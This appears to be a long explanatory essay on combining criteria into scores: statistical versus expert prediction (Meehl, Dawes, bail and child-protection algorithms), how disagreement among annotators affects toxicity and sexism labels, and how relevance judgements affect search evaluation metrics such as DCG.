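A partial order removes options that nobody should want and leaves the rest unranked. But it ranks fewer pairs as the number of criteria grows. If scores on different criteria were unrelated, one option in a pair would beat the other on both of two criteria half the time, but on all of five criteria only about 6% of the time. A patient choosing among four hospitals may find a shortlist of three useful, but a feed choosing from thousands of posts would still have most of them left.

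The economist Amartya Sen argues that a choice is justified if no available option is better, so someone can choose anything on the shortlist. People can also shorten the list by agreeing roughly on the weights. In the three-post example, everyone who gives informativeness more than half the weight gets the order A, B, C, so they don't need to settle whether it deserves 0.55 or 0.8.

In December 2026, UNDP tried setting two separate scores side by side. Its *Human Development Report 2026* introduced a Nature Relationship Index covering 152 countries and territories and left the Human Development Index unchanged. Countries with low and very high human development had almost the same average on the new index, 0.62 and 0.61, which a combined score would have hidden. UNDP's *The Nature Relationship Index* (2026) lists countries alphabetically within each development group in its opening chart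 and warns readers not to make much of small differences.

The new index itself combines six indicators, so the separation is only partial. It also did not stop others from ranking countries. The Leverhulme Centre for Nature Recovery's *UN has scored nations based on environmental stewardship* (2026) carried a headline explaining why the UK had come 20th. Separate scores leave the weighting to whoever reads them, and a minister who compares two columns by eye may use different weights on different days without noticing. A single published formula would at least treat every country the same way.

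A distribution shows the spread that an average hides. Two films can both average three stars, one because everybody found it passable and the other because half the audience loved it and half hated it. Seeing the spread helps someone who knows which half they usually belong to. A host choosing a film for ten guests can see the risk that some of them will hate it, but still has to decide whether to take that risk.

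A distribution can also show how much a ranking depends on its weights. In the table of posts, A and C each come first under some weights and last under others, while B is second whenever the weights are unequal. This gives a cautious editor a reason to choose B, which the editor would not see using only one set of weights.

Institutions often summarise the spread around an average in another number. UNDP publishes a version of its development index that falls as inequality rises, and on the 2023 figures this lowered Nepal's score from 0.622 to 0.437. The adjustment accounts for inequality that the national averages leave out, but UNDP had to choose how heavily to penalise it.

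Some experimental feeds let each person choose how much weight to give each value, which avoids imposing one scale on everybody. Once a person has set the weights, the separate scores combine into one number for that person, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes, and the system can rank in the ordinary way. But users have to know how a weight of 0.6 on informativeness would change the feed, and those who leave the settings alone get the designer's weights.

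Personal weights also don't help much when a group has to share one outcome. Two readers can have different feeds, but a town with money for either a clinic or a library will get only one. Boot (2017) quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who doubted that any scale could show which policy contributes more when policies serve different public goods. The council could ask residents for their weights, but it would still have to decide how to combine them.

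## The view that leaving out context improves decisions

Many psychologists who study judgement would be wary of asking an experienced official to consider everything and choose between a clinic and a library, even when a council can't settle on weights for them. Their evidence comes from predictions that researchers could later check, such as whether a patient was psychotic or a student would do well. In most of these tests, people who considered each case as a whole did no better than a sum of a few recorded facts, and often did worse.

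### Clinical and statistical prediction

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which examined two ways of combining information about a person. In one, a clinician reads the file and forms an overall judgement. In the other, a statistical rule gives each recorded fact a fixed weight and adds up the results. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, and their results strongly favoured the rule. By 1965 he counted only one study in which clinicians had done better, and another psychologist disputed that one.

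*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the largest summary, combined 136 studies of health and behaviour. Fixed rules were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. Meehl's own count, in a 1996 preface quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, put the share favouring the clinician at no more than 5%. On any of these figures, a large share of the studies were close to a tie. A tie still favours the rule if it costs less than the expert, but it gives little reason to distrust experts.

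Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, asked how good the weights have to be in a rule that predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of facts. Staff at the University of Oregon had rated 111 graduate students in psychology. Dawes tried to predict these ratings from three facts known at admission: a test score, undergraduate grades and how selective the student's college was. The admissions committee's own judgements had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ratings, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. A rule that gave the three facts equal weight had a correlation of 0.48. The committee's figure covers only 23 of the students, so the exact gap is uncertain.

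Equal weighting requires first putting the facts on a common scale, usually by dividing each by its typical spread. Suppose one applicant has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another has 680 and 3.7. If test scores typically differ from the average by 80 points and grades by 0.25, the first applicant leads by 0.9 units on the test but trails by 1.6 on grades, so equal weights favour the second.

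Dawes collected similar comparisons from other studies. These are the correlations with the true outcome:

| Prediction | People | Model of each person | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, by clinicians | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades, by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
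| Staff ratings, by Oregon's committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

A "model of each person" is a formula that imitates someone's past judgements and is then used in place of that person. Dawes and a colleague drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each study, fixing only the direction so that better grades always counted in a student's favour, and even these rules did better on average than the people. Researchers chose the fitted weights to match known outcomes and then tested them on other cases. The fitted weights clearly beat equal weights only in the top row, which had 861 patients to learn from. With few cases, fitted weights pick up coincidences, and Dawes thought they needed 15 to 20 cases per fact to be worth using.

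Crude weights work because different weightings often produce much the same order. If X and Y are unrelated and equally spread out, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8. In the example of the three posts, a small change in the weights reversed the ranking because the most informative post was also the least enjoyable. Dawes's result generally holds only when the facts are not negatively related. On shortlists they often are, because a candidate who is weak on one criterion usually needs to be strong on another to get that far. Equal weights are therefore safer for sorting a large and varied pool than for choosing among the finalists.

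### Why people do worse with the same facts

Dawes's explanation is that people are good at deciding what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors examined biopsies, recorded several features of each and then rated overall severity. Their overall ratings were almost unrelated to how long patients survived, but a formula using the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival.

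Having more facts can make them harder to combine. In another study, 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They asked for five financial ratios and classified 74% of the firms correctly on average. Using just one of those ratios, assets to liabilities, would have classified 80% correctly, and only nine officers did better than that.

Another reason is inconsistency. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use that word for unwanted variation in judgements of the same case. A doctor may weigh the same symptoms differently on Monday and Friday, and two doctors may differ on the same day. Leaving aside whatever nobody could have predicted, the error in repeated judgements of one case has two parts:

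average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a tutor's predictions of a student's final mark are right on average but typically vary by 10 points from day to day. The predictions' average squared error is 100. A formula that ignores the student's circumstances might be 6 points too low every time, for a squared error of 36. The tutor knows more about the student, but the formula predicts the mark better. If leaving out the circumstances had made the formula 12 points too low, the tutor would have done better.

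The models of people in Dawes's table fit this account, because the same facts always produce the same answer. But random weights did about as well as those models, which suggests that the people's weights reflected little expertise beyond knowing which facts were good signs and which were bad.

Dawes found no study in which experts beat a rule when both had only the same recorded facts. Such studies can show that people combine facts badly, but not whether they would decide better if they also knew something nobody had recorded.

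### The broken leg

Meehl also described the best-known objection to following a rule. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Anyone sensible who then learned that the professor had just broken a leg would stop predicting the trip. A designer can't list every such fact in advance, and most are too rare to show up in the data.

A broken leg is an easy exception to justify, because anyone can verify it and it almost settles the question. Most reasons for overruling a score, such as an applicant's charm at interview, are weaker. Dawes points out that admitting someone with a low score because of a special talent means rejecting someone with a higher score, who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for.

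People may also abandon a rule because its mistakes are easy to see. A hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors, though Dawes knew of no clinician who had ever outperformed it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in experiments, called algorithm aversion, in which people trusted an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake, even when it was still more accurate than the available human.

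### Bail decisions

Bail hearings are a harder test for rules, because judges can have information that an algorithm lacks. American judges decide whether to jail defendants before trial largely by predicting what the defendants would do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model on past cases to make the same prediction. In one simulation, using the model cut crime by up to 24.7% without changing the number of people jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Violent crime also fell, and the model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

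Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. If judges jailed certain people for good reasons that weren't in the data, a model that learned only from released defendants could wrongly rate similar people as safe. Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this partly by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges, so that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. Researchers can take the lenient judges' 90, let the model choose ten more to jail, and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judges' 80. The outcomes are known because everyone in both groups of 80 was released. In the headline estimates, the model also releases some people whom judges had jailed, so those estimates depend on assumptions about how those people would have behaved.

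*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendations. The study covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overruled the algorithm in 18% of cases. To avoid confusing leniency with poor judgement, the researchers compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants.

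On average, the judges' overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance. The remaining 10%, about six judges, did better.

The better and worse judges overruled the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants. They seemed to differ in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, and the worse judges put more on demographic facts such as race. The worse judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence. For them, the additional context was mostly noise. The successful judges are too few to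 establish what good judgement consists of, but they do show that the missing context can be useful.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received a risk assessment in randomly selected bail hearings. The assessment was based on nine factors covering age and criminal history. Seeing it did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following it automatically would have been worse than the judge's own decisions on several measures, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have behaved well.

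Part of the difference may come from the cut-off. In hearings where the judge did not see the assessment, it recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25%. A stricter cut-off flags more harmless people even if the underlying ranking is good, and the comparison in the mid-Atlantic city removed this effect. The Wisconsin experiment also largely reflects one judge, who may have been unusually good. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to, but the Wisconsin result is a reason not to assume that any published score will outperform the person using it.

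### What people add to a score

People often disregard scores. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, overrides are common and advice has modest effects. In one laboratory study, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's recommendation. How much this matters depends on whether the people disregarding a score had something useful to add to it.

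Scores that leave out context sometimes improve decisions, and the best evidence for this comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681. Teams of social workers had only minutes to decide whether to investigate each reported family. For a random selection of families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. Giving teams this option reduced later hospital admissions for injuries by 21% without increasing the number of investigations.

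The teams did not simply investigate more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that the score saved them from searching through old records, so they talked more about the family's structure and recent changes. They may also have been answering a different question from the algorithm, which predicted how much danger a child was in. A team also had to judge whether a visit would help, and a child at high risk may already be getting all the help an agency can offer. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This estimate is less certain than the 21% figure because the law and practical constraints ruled out letting the algorithm decide, so the researchers had to estimate what would have happened if it had.

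College advising offers weaker support. At Georgia State University, five advisers held 5,269 meetings with students and recorded what they did, such as correcting a timetable or recommending career counselling. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) checked whether these actions were related to students' later results after accounting for the facts available to an algorithm. They estimate that two out of three actions were plausibly based on expert use of other information, and the advisers' notes mention money troubles, personal circumstances and career plans. But an adviser who noticed that a student was in trouble and gave useless advice could produce the same pattern. The researchers say passing their test is necessary but not sufficient for expertise. The programme raised graduation rates at Georgia State but had no significant benefit at the ten other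 institutions in the trial.

Whether to make an exception can also depend on circumstances that have little to do with the case. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who can make only a limited number of exceptions and must decide when to use them. With two decisions left and one exception, the worker should use it now only if the gain is at least the average gain expected from the next case. If half of all cases offer no gain and the rest offer 10 points on average, the threshold is 5. When a few cases offer enormous gains, the worker should wait for them, which amounts to saving exceptions for broken-leg cases.

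Real caseworkers may not be so patient. In homelessness services in St Louis, where workers choose between emergency shelter and scarce transitional housing, they made exceptions most often on Mondays and early in the financial year, and more often when places became free. A household's chance of an exception may therefore depend on the day its case comes up, although staffing and the timing of new cases could also explain the pattern. The researchers also had to infer the standard rule from past decisions, so some apparent exceptions may have followed a rule they missed.

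### Rules that people can inspect

Besides the case for their accuracy, simple scores make favouritism harder when the rule is published, because an official who wants to help a friend has to change the rule for everyone or be seen to break it. In 1970 Dawes suggested that a University of Oregon committee use a points system, based on merit and need, to divide cuts in fellowships among departments. The committee replied that human judgement could not be systematised. Six months later it adopted such a system because it had realised that it could not defend cuts based on intuition.

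Rules can also show people what they are disagreeing about. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet that would stop attackers more effectively, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts to argue for or against particular bullets. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman instead asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and had the experts rate each bullet on stopping power, risk of serious injury and danger to bystanders. When the policymakers could not agree on how much weight to give each factor, the researchers weighted them equally. The bullet chosen this way stopped attackers more effectively than the existing one and was less likely to injure people, and the city council and all the other parties accepted it.

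The new bullet was better than the old one on every criterion, so its advantage did not depend on the weights. But Dawes notes that eight bullets could not be beaten on both stopping power and harm, and choosing among them required weights. Getting everyone to accept equal weights was a political achievement, but it doesn't make those weights correct.

A fixed rule is also easier to audit. Researchers could check the health-cost algorithm on tens of thousands of patients, but they could not have had one doctor assess them all. A defendant can object to one of nine listed factors more easily than to a judge's impression. These benefits depend on access to the rule, so a company that keeps its formula secret provides few of them.

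Rules can also change who takes the blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive recommendations. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. These results are consistent with recommendations making some decisions less risky for judges, perhaps because a judge can point to the recommendation if a released defendant commits a crime. That could free judges from excessive caution, but it could also let them avoid responsibility for a bad decision, as the officials Porter describes did with their numbers.

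People judged by a score may still feel that nobody has listened. Dawes overheard a woman complain that a university had rejected her on "mere numbers" without an interview, and asked how it could know what she was like. His answer was that it couldn't, but that it wouldn't have found out from an interview either. Her grades reflected several years of work, and he thought it was arrogant to expect a better judgement from half an hour of conversation.

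This is a good reply if her complaint was about accuracy. But a hearing also lets people correct mistakes in their records and get an answer to their reasons, which they may value even if the decision stays the same. A university could interview applicants, record any relevant facts and then apply its rule, though this would not help someone whose reason the rule did not cover. Leaving the decision to a person does not guarantee a hearing either. In the mid-Atlantic city, bail judges usually decided before speaking to the defendant, and hearings generally lasted less than five minutes.

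### Where a score is most likely to win

The case for scores is strongest when people agree on the outcome, and many of the classic studies used outcomes that were easy to record, such as first-year grades, which are only a small part of what a university hopes its students will achieve. Dawes accepted that the outcomes were "short-term and unprofound", but said that critics had failed in 25 years to find a longer-term outcome on which experts did better than the rule. Putting the burden of proof on critics favors the rule, because long-term outcomes are much harder to study. Similarly, an evaluation of a bail algorithm counts the missed court dates it prevents, but leaves out the jobs and homes that people lose in jail unless somebody adds them.

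Circumstances also need to stay much the same, because a rule relies on facts keeping the meaning they had in past cases. The mid-Atlantic city updated its algorithm several times as its defendants changed, and stopped using it in early 2020 when the pandemic ended in-person interviews. Staff can only make such updates in time if results arrive quickly. Missed court dates usually come to light within months, but a graduate school may have to wait decades, and admit another twenty classes, before it learns whether the people it chose did important work. Dawes would still have used equal weights for that choice because he thought intuition had no better record, and he may well have been right.

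## Whether disagreement over labels and search relevance is error or information

Meehl and Dawes could check a prediction against a later outcome, such as a student's grades, but people who label comments for a classifier seldom have anything like that to check against. Suppose ten people read two comments, and none of them calls the first toxic but four call the second toxic. A majority vote labels both "not toxic", so a classifier trained on those labels learns to treat the two comments the same way. The vote corrects a mistake if the four misread the second comment, but it discards information a moderator may need if they understood it and have a different idea of what is toxic.

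### The assumption of one correct label

Researchers who built labelled datasets traditionally assumed that each item had one correct label. They blamed disagreement on carelessness or bad instructions, and wrote longer guidelines to reduce it. Dawid and Skene formalised this assumption in 1979 with a method that treats each item's true label as hidden and estimates how often each labeller gets it wrong. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) describes their method as the basis of many later ones.

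Suppose toxic and harmless comments are equally common, one labeller is right 90% of the time, and two others are right 60% of the time. The first says "toxic" and the other two say "not toxic". The probability of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the comment is toxic, and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it isn't. That makes the comment 80% likely to be toxic, so the method labels it toxic even though most of the labellers said it wasn't.

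This is sensible if there is a fact to get right. But the method estimates each person's accuracy only from how well their labels agree with everyone else's, so a careful reader with an unusual view gets a low accuracy, just as a careless one does. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research from seven leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, call treating disagreement as technical noise a "consensus trap".

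Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, had already argued that "disagreement is not noise but signal". They asked people to name the medical relation between two highlighted terms in a sentence. Everyone agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They disagreed about one that described how people used DDT to control the insects that carry typhus during the Second World War, when antibiotics were in short supply. A reader can infer from the second sentence that antibiotics treat typhus, since the shortage would hardly matter otherwise, but the sentence doesn't state it. The disagreement shows that the sentence is vague, and a developer could give it less weight in training.

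Stricter guidelines can remove a split like this without improving the labels. One set told labellers to assume that geographic relations never change. Under that rule, a sentence about Monica Lewinsky going somewhere to escape the chaos of the nation's capital counts as placing her in the capital. Experts agreed with one another on only 30% of the sentences, and they were more likely than other readers to mark a relation that they knew to be true but that the sentence did not express.

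Aroyo and Welty's evidence supports the claim that some sentences have more than one reasonable reading, which is much weaker than their conclusion that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative". They still treat some labellers as unreliable. They set aside the least clear sentences, then look for people who keep disagreeing with the crowd and do not generally agree with anyone else. They report that these checks are more than 90% effective. A labeller who keeps disagreeing with the crowd will pass if a few others share their readings, but may be rejected if nobody does.

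### How much of the disagreement is noise

If labellers disagreed only through carelessness, more ratings should make a single answer stand out. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this in 2019 by having 50 people judge how far one sentence follows from another. According to *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), they found that the disagreements were reproducible. Aroyo and Welty likewise found that the spread of answers stabilised at about 15 to 20 people per sentence and changed little with up to 50. Most datasets have far fewer labellers per item, so they give only a rough idea of how divided people are.

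Agreement can also hide ambiguity. In an example from *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022), 82 of 100 labellers thought that a sentence about technological advancement implied advancement in electronics, although technology can advance in other ways. Even a majority that large may just mean that most people thought of the same reading first.

Some disagreement is noise. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which labellers gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Suppose three people giving yes-or-no labels share the same view of every item, and each slips independently with probability *e*. A person who labels an item twice gives different answers with probability 2e(1 − e), and the three people split with probability 3e(1 − e), which is 1.5 times as high. If each person contradicts themselves on 25% of items, slips alone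 would split the three on more than a third of items. Researchers who don't ask anyone to label the same item twice can't tell these slips apart from real differences in views.

### Who disagrees with whom

*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) lists four sources of disagreement about toxic comments: differences between the raters, problems with the text, unclear instructions and true randomness. Better instructions can reduce this disagreement, and showing raters the surrounding conversation may reduce it further, but neither will make people with different values agree.

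Labellers' beliefs affect what they call toxic. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) cites studies in which conservative labellers were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and in which white and non-white labellers rated racist language differently. A company whose labellers are mostly conservative will therefore tend to get different majority labels from one whose labellers are mostly liberal, even if both groups are equally careful.

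Zhang and Çöltekin also tried to predict individual labels in a hate speech dataset with more than 2,000 labellers. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the comments that people call hateful and wrongly flags few others. A model trained on majority labels scored 0.415. One that predicted each person's labels separately, using only the text, scored 0.608. Their best model also used the labellers' attributes, including age, education, race and political ideology, and scored 0.725.

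An earlier study of one of their two datasets had found no benefit from such attributes. It grouped people by one attribute at a time, and Zhang and Çöltekin think its model also had too few labels per person to learn from. Their own model may partly have learned the habits of individuals, because nearly all the same people labelled the training and test comments, and someone's age, education, race, sexuality and politics together may come close to identifying them. Xu and Jurgens caution that the effect of identity depends on the task, and report that moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did. A panel that matches the population by age and sex could still be unrepresentative in its moral values.

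### Models that keep the votes

Developers can keep different amounts of the disagreement when they train a classifier. Suppose three people judge whether three comments are sexist:

| Comment | Labeller 1 | Labeller 2 | Labeller 3 | Majority label | Share saying "sexist" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sexist | 3/3 |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | Sexist | 2/3 |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | Sexist | 2/3 |

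A model trained on majority labels is given the same label for all three comments. Training on vote shares, which researchers call soft labels, separates A from the other two but not B from C. A model that predicts each labeller's vote separately learns from all nine votes and retains the information about who disagreed. Such a model usually has one shared part that processes the text and a separate output for each labeller.

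Giving a model a separate output for each labeller becomes impractical when there are thousands of labellers who have each judged only a few comments. Developers can instead represent each person by a list of numbers, learned from that person's labels, and combine it with the text. A method called jury learning lets a developer choose a panel, for example one with a certain number of women, and use the votes the model predicts for its members. The developer still has to decide whose views should count, but does so openly instead of inheriting a panel from whoever signed up for the work.

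Researchers need different scores for these models, because accuracy against the majority label ignores everything the models were meant to keep. For separate predictions, they can count how often the model gets each person's label wrong. For shares, they can use the Manhattan distance, which for a yes-or-no label is

distance = 2 × |s − ŝ|,

where s is the share of people who said "sexist" and ŝ is the share the model predicted. On comment B, a model that is certain the comment is sexist has a distance of 2 × |2/3 − 1| = 0.67, while one that predicts 60% has a distance of 0.13.

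A model's average distance can fall without the model learning which comments divide people. Suppose it predicts 100% for all three comments in the table and a developer lowers every prediction to 85%. The distance on A rises from 0 to 0.3, and the distances on B and C each fall from 0.67 to 0.37. The average falls, even though the model still gives A and B the same prediction.

### Sexism labels in three Arabic dialects

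Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, tested all three kinds of training on 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled all its comments and disagreed on 34.1% of them. Each labeller was at least 95% accurate on comments with clear answers, and when they labelled 96 comments a second time, they repeated their earlier answer 93.4% of the time on average. By the 1.5 rule, slips at that rate would have caused disagreement on about 10% of comments, so most of the disagreements probably reflect different views of what is sexist. The three Moroccan labellers, for instance, called between 33% and 55% of the same comments sexist.

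Judged against the majority label, the main models were wrong on 30% to 45% of the split comments and 9% to 23% of the unanimous ones. A labeller picked at random from the three would disagree with the majority on a third of the split comments. The models did about as well as a person would on those comments, and much of their measured error came from agreeing with the labeller in the minority.

Models with similar scores made opposite mistakes. On the combined test set, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had an F1 score of 0.799, averaged over the sexist and non-sexist classes, and a small Arabic model trained on the dataset had 0.771. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too many comments as sexist, including religious advice about modesty, such as a comment telling a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation. The small Arabic models more often missed sexism that contained no obvious insult, such as a statement that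 a wife's duty is obedience. A platform that chose between these models by score alone could silence religious discussion or leave sexist statements up, without knowing which to expect.

Keeping the votes would not have prevented all of this. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged 35 pieces of religious or modesty advice that the small models got right. All three labellers had called 23 of them not sexist, so those 23 are ordinary errors by the labellers' standard. Some other mistakes came from missing context. All the strongest systems missed 14 comments that the majority called sexist, and six of these were sexist only in light of the video or the surrounding thread.

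Training on the disagreement helped only a little. Averaged over the small models and the three dialects, the distance between the predictions and the labellers' votes fell from 0.508 with majority labels to 0.486 with soft labels and 0.470 with separate predictions. The change was statistically clear in only five of 16 comparisons, and accuracy against the majority label hardly changed. Soft labels mostly brought predictions closer to the votes on split comments and further from them on unanimous ones, much as lowering every prediction to 85% would. Given one split comment and one unanimous comment, the best model could identify the split one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 60% for a simple model based on word frequencies.

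The test was hard because three votes are weak evidence of how a whole community would divide. A fourth Egyptian labeller would have disagreed with some of the panel's unanimous labels. All nine labellers were also aged 20 to 31, and each panel had two men and one woman.

### People with unusual opinions

Models that predict each person's labels might help protect minority views. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested whose labels these models predict best by running 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets. For each labeller, they calculated the average share of other people who had rated the same text differently, then compared it with how badly the algorithms predicted that labeller's remaining ratings.

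The algorithms did worse for people who disagreed with others more. For each additional standard deviation of disagreement, squared error was higher by 0.025 of the squared length of the rating scale (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). On a scale from 0 to 100, if the typical error for an average labeller were 20 points, it would be about 25 points for someone who disagreed one standard deviation more. The number of labels a person had contributed made no significant difference, so people who disagree more may not be able to reduce the error by rating more comments.

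Lowmanstone and colleagues see this as evidence of a bias towards people with popular opinions. That is plausible, because an algorithm with little information about someone does best by predicting that they agree with the majority. But a labeller who clicks at random also disagrees with others often, and no algorithm can predict that person's labels well. The study relied on the datasets' creators to exclude such people. Restricting the comparison to labellers who give consistent answers when asked the same question twice would help separate unpopular opinions from careless labelling.

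### How a ranking of search results gets a score

Search engineers also depend on labels, because somebody has to decide which pages are relevant to a query before anyone can score a ranking. They usually work with a test collection, made up of a fixed set of documents, test queries, and assessors' judgements of which documents are relevant to each query. Coghlan, Chia and colleagues (2025) note in *Control Search Rankings, Control the World* that relevance is contested, but that assessors typically judge whether a page is about the same topic as the query.

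Assessors often give grades, for example from 0 for an irrelevant page to 3 for an excellent one. A popular way to combine them is discounted cumulative gain, or DCG. It is the sum, over all positions in the list, of

(2^grade − 1) / log₂(position + 1).

The numerator turns grades of 0, 1, 2 and 3 into gains of 0, 1, 3 and 7, so one excellent page is worth more than two good ones. The denominator grows from 1 for the first position to about 1.58 for the second, and it keeps growing, so pages further down, where fewer people look, count for less. Engineers usually divide the total by the score of the best possible order to get a normalised score between 0 and 1.

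Suppose a searcher grades page A as 3 and page B as 2. Putting A first scores 7 + 3/1.58 = 8.89. Putting B first scores 3 + 7/1.58 = 7.42, or 0.83 of the best. A second searcher types the same words but would swap the two grades:

| Order | First searcher | Second searcher | Using their average grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 8.89 | 7.42 | 7.60 |
| B, then A | 7.42 | 8.89 | 7.60 |

Averaging the grades gives both pages 2.5, so either order has a perfect normalised score of 1, although one of the two searchers gets only 0.83.

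Averaging can also change which page comes first. In British English, "chemist" can mean a scientist or a pharmacy. Suppose half of the people who search for it want a pharmacy and grade a pharmacy's page 3, while the other half grade it 0. Everyone gives 2 to a page that explains both meanings. By average grade, the explanatory page ranks first, with 2 against 1.5. If the engineer converts the same grades to gains before averaging, the pharmacy's page ranks first, with 3.5 against 3.

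Cases like this are common because people type so little. *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search* (Deepak P, Steinhoff and Simoes, 2024) cites studies in which the average query had 2.35 words in 1999 and 3.08 in 2012. Someone who types the names of two cities may want to travel between them or to compare their living costs. The paper suggests that engineers may need to judge a page's relevance over a range of possible needs instead of a single one.

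In *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement* (2015), Demeester, Aly and colleagues built some of this uncertainty into the score by replacing the arbitrary gains with the probability that a random user would find a page relevant, given the grade one assessor gave it. This matters most for the top grades, where their earlier research had found especially strong disagreement. An engineer can estimate these probabilities from a small set of pages judged by two people and apply them to the many pages judged by only one. But every page with the same grade gets the same probability, so the score reflects how much people disagree on average without identifying the pages they disagree about.

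### Why the ranking of systems barely changes

Search researchers have long known that assessors disagree about relevance. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, asked whether this disagreement makes test collections useless for comparing systems. She worked at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the TREC search evaluations. According to NIST slides, three assessors independently judged documents for each query, and 14 took part in all.

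Voorhees measured agreement by overlap, the number of documents that two assessors both call relevant divided by the number that at least one calls relevant. If each marks 15 documents as relevant and they have ten in common, they have marked 20 between them and the overlap is 0.5. She found overlaps between 0.301 and 0.494, according to *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012).

She then ranked the search systems again using different combinations of these judgements. NIST gives the average correlation between the rankings (Kendall's tau) as 0.938, which means that about 97% of pairs of systems kept their order.

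The two results are compatible because a system's score is an average over many queries. Suppose changing the assessor typically moves the gap between two systems by 0.1 on a single query, sometimes one way and sometimes the other. Over 48 independent queries, the average gap moves by only about 0.1/√48, or 0.014, so the higher-scoring system stays ahead unless the two were nearly tied.

Later studies mostly agree. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise on a 2019 test collection and again found low agreement but largely stable rankings. In *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023), second assessors judged 28 topics, and the correlations between system rankings were lower, in some cases not far above 0.5. At 0.5, a quarter of the pairs of systems would change places. The overview still concludes that the order may not change much,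 and notes that chance has more influence with so few topics.

The averaging argument fails if assessors all lean the same way. Demeester and colleagues cite research in which using assessors with a different task and expertise significantly changed how systems compared. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) cites another study, in which systematic errors shifted the rankings even though assessors mostly agreed on the labels. Such errors are a particular concern when one language model replaces a panel of assessors, because it may make the same mistake on every query.

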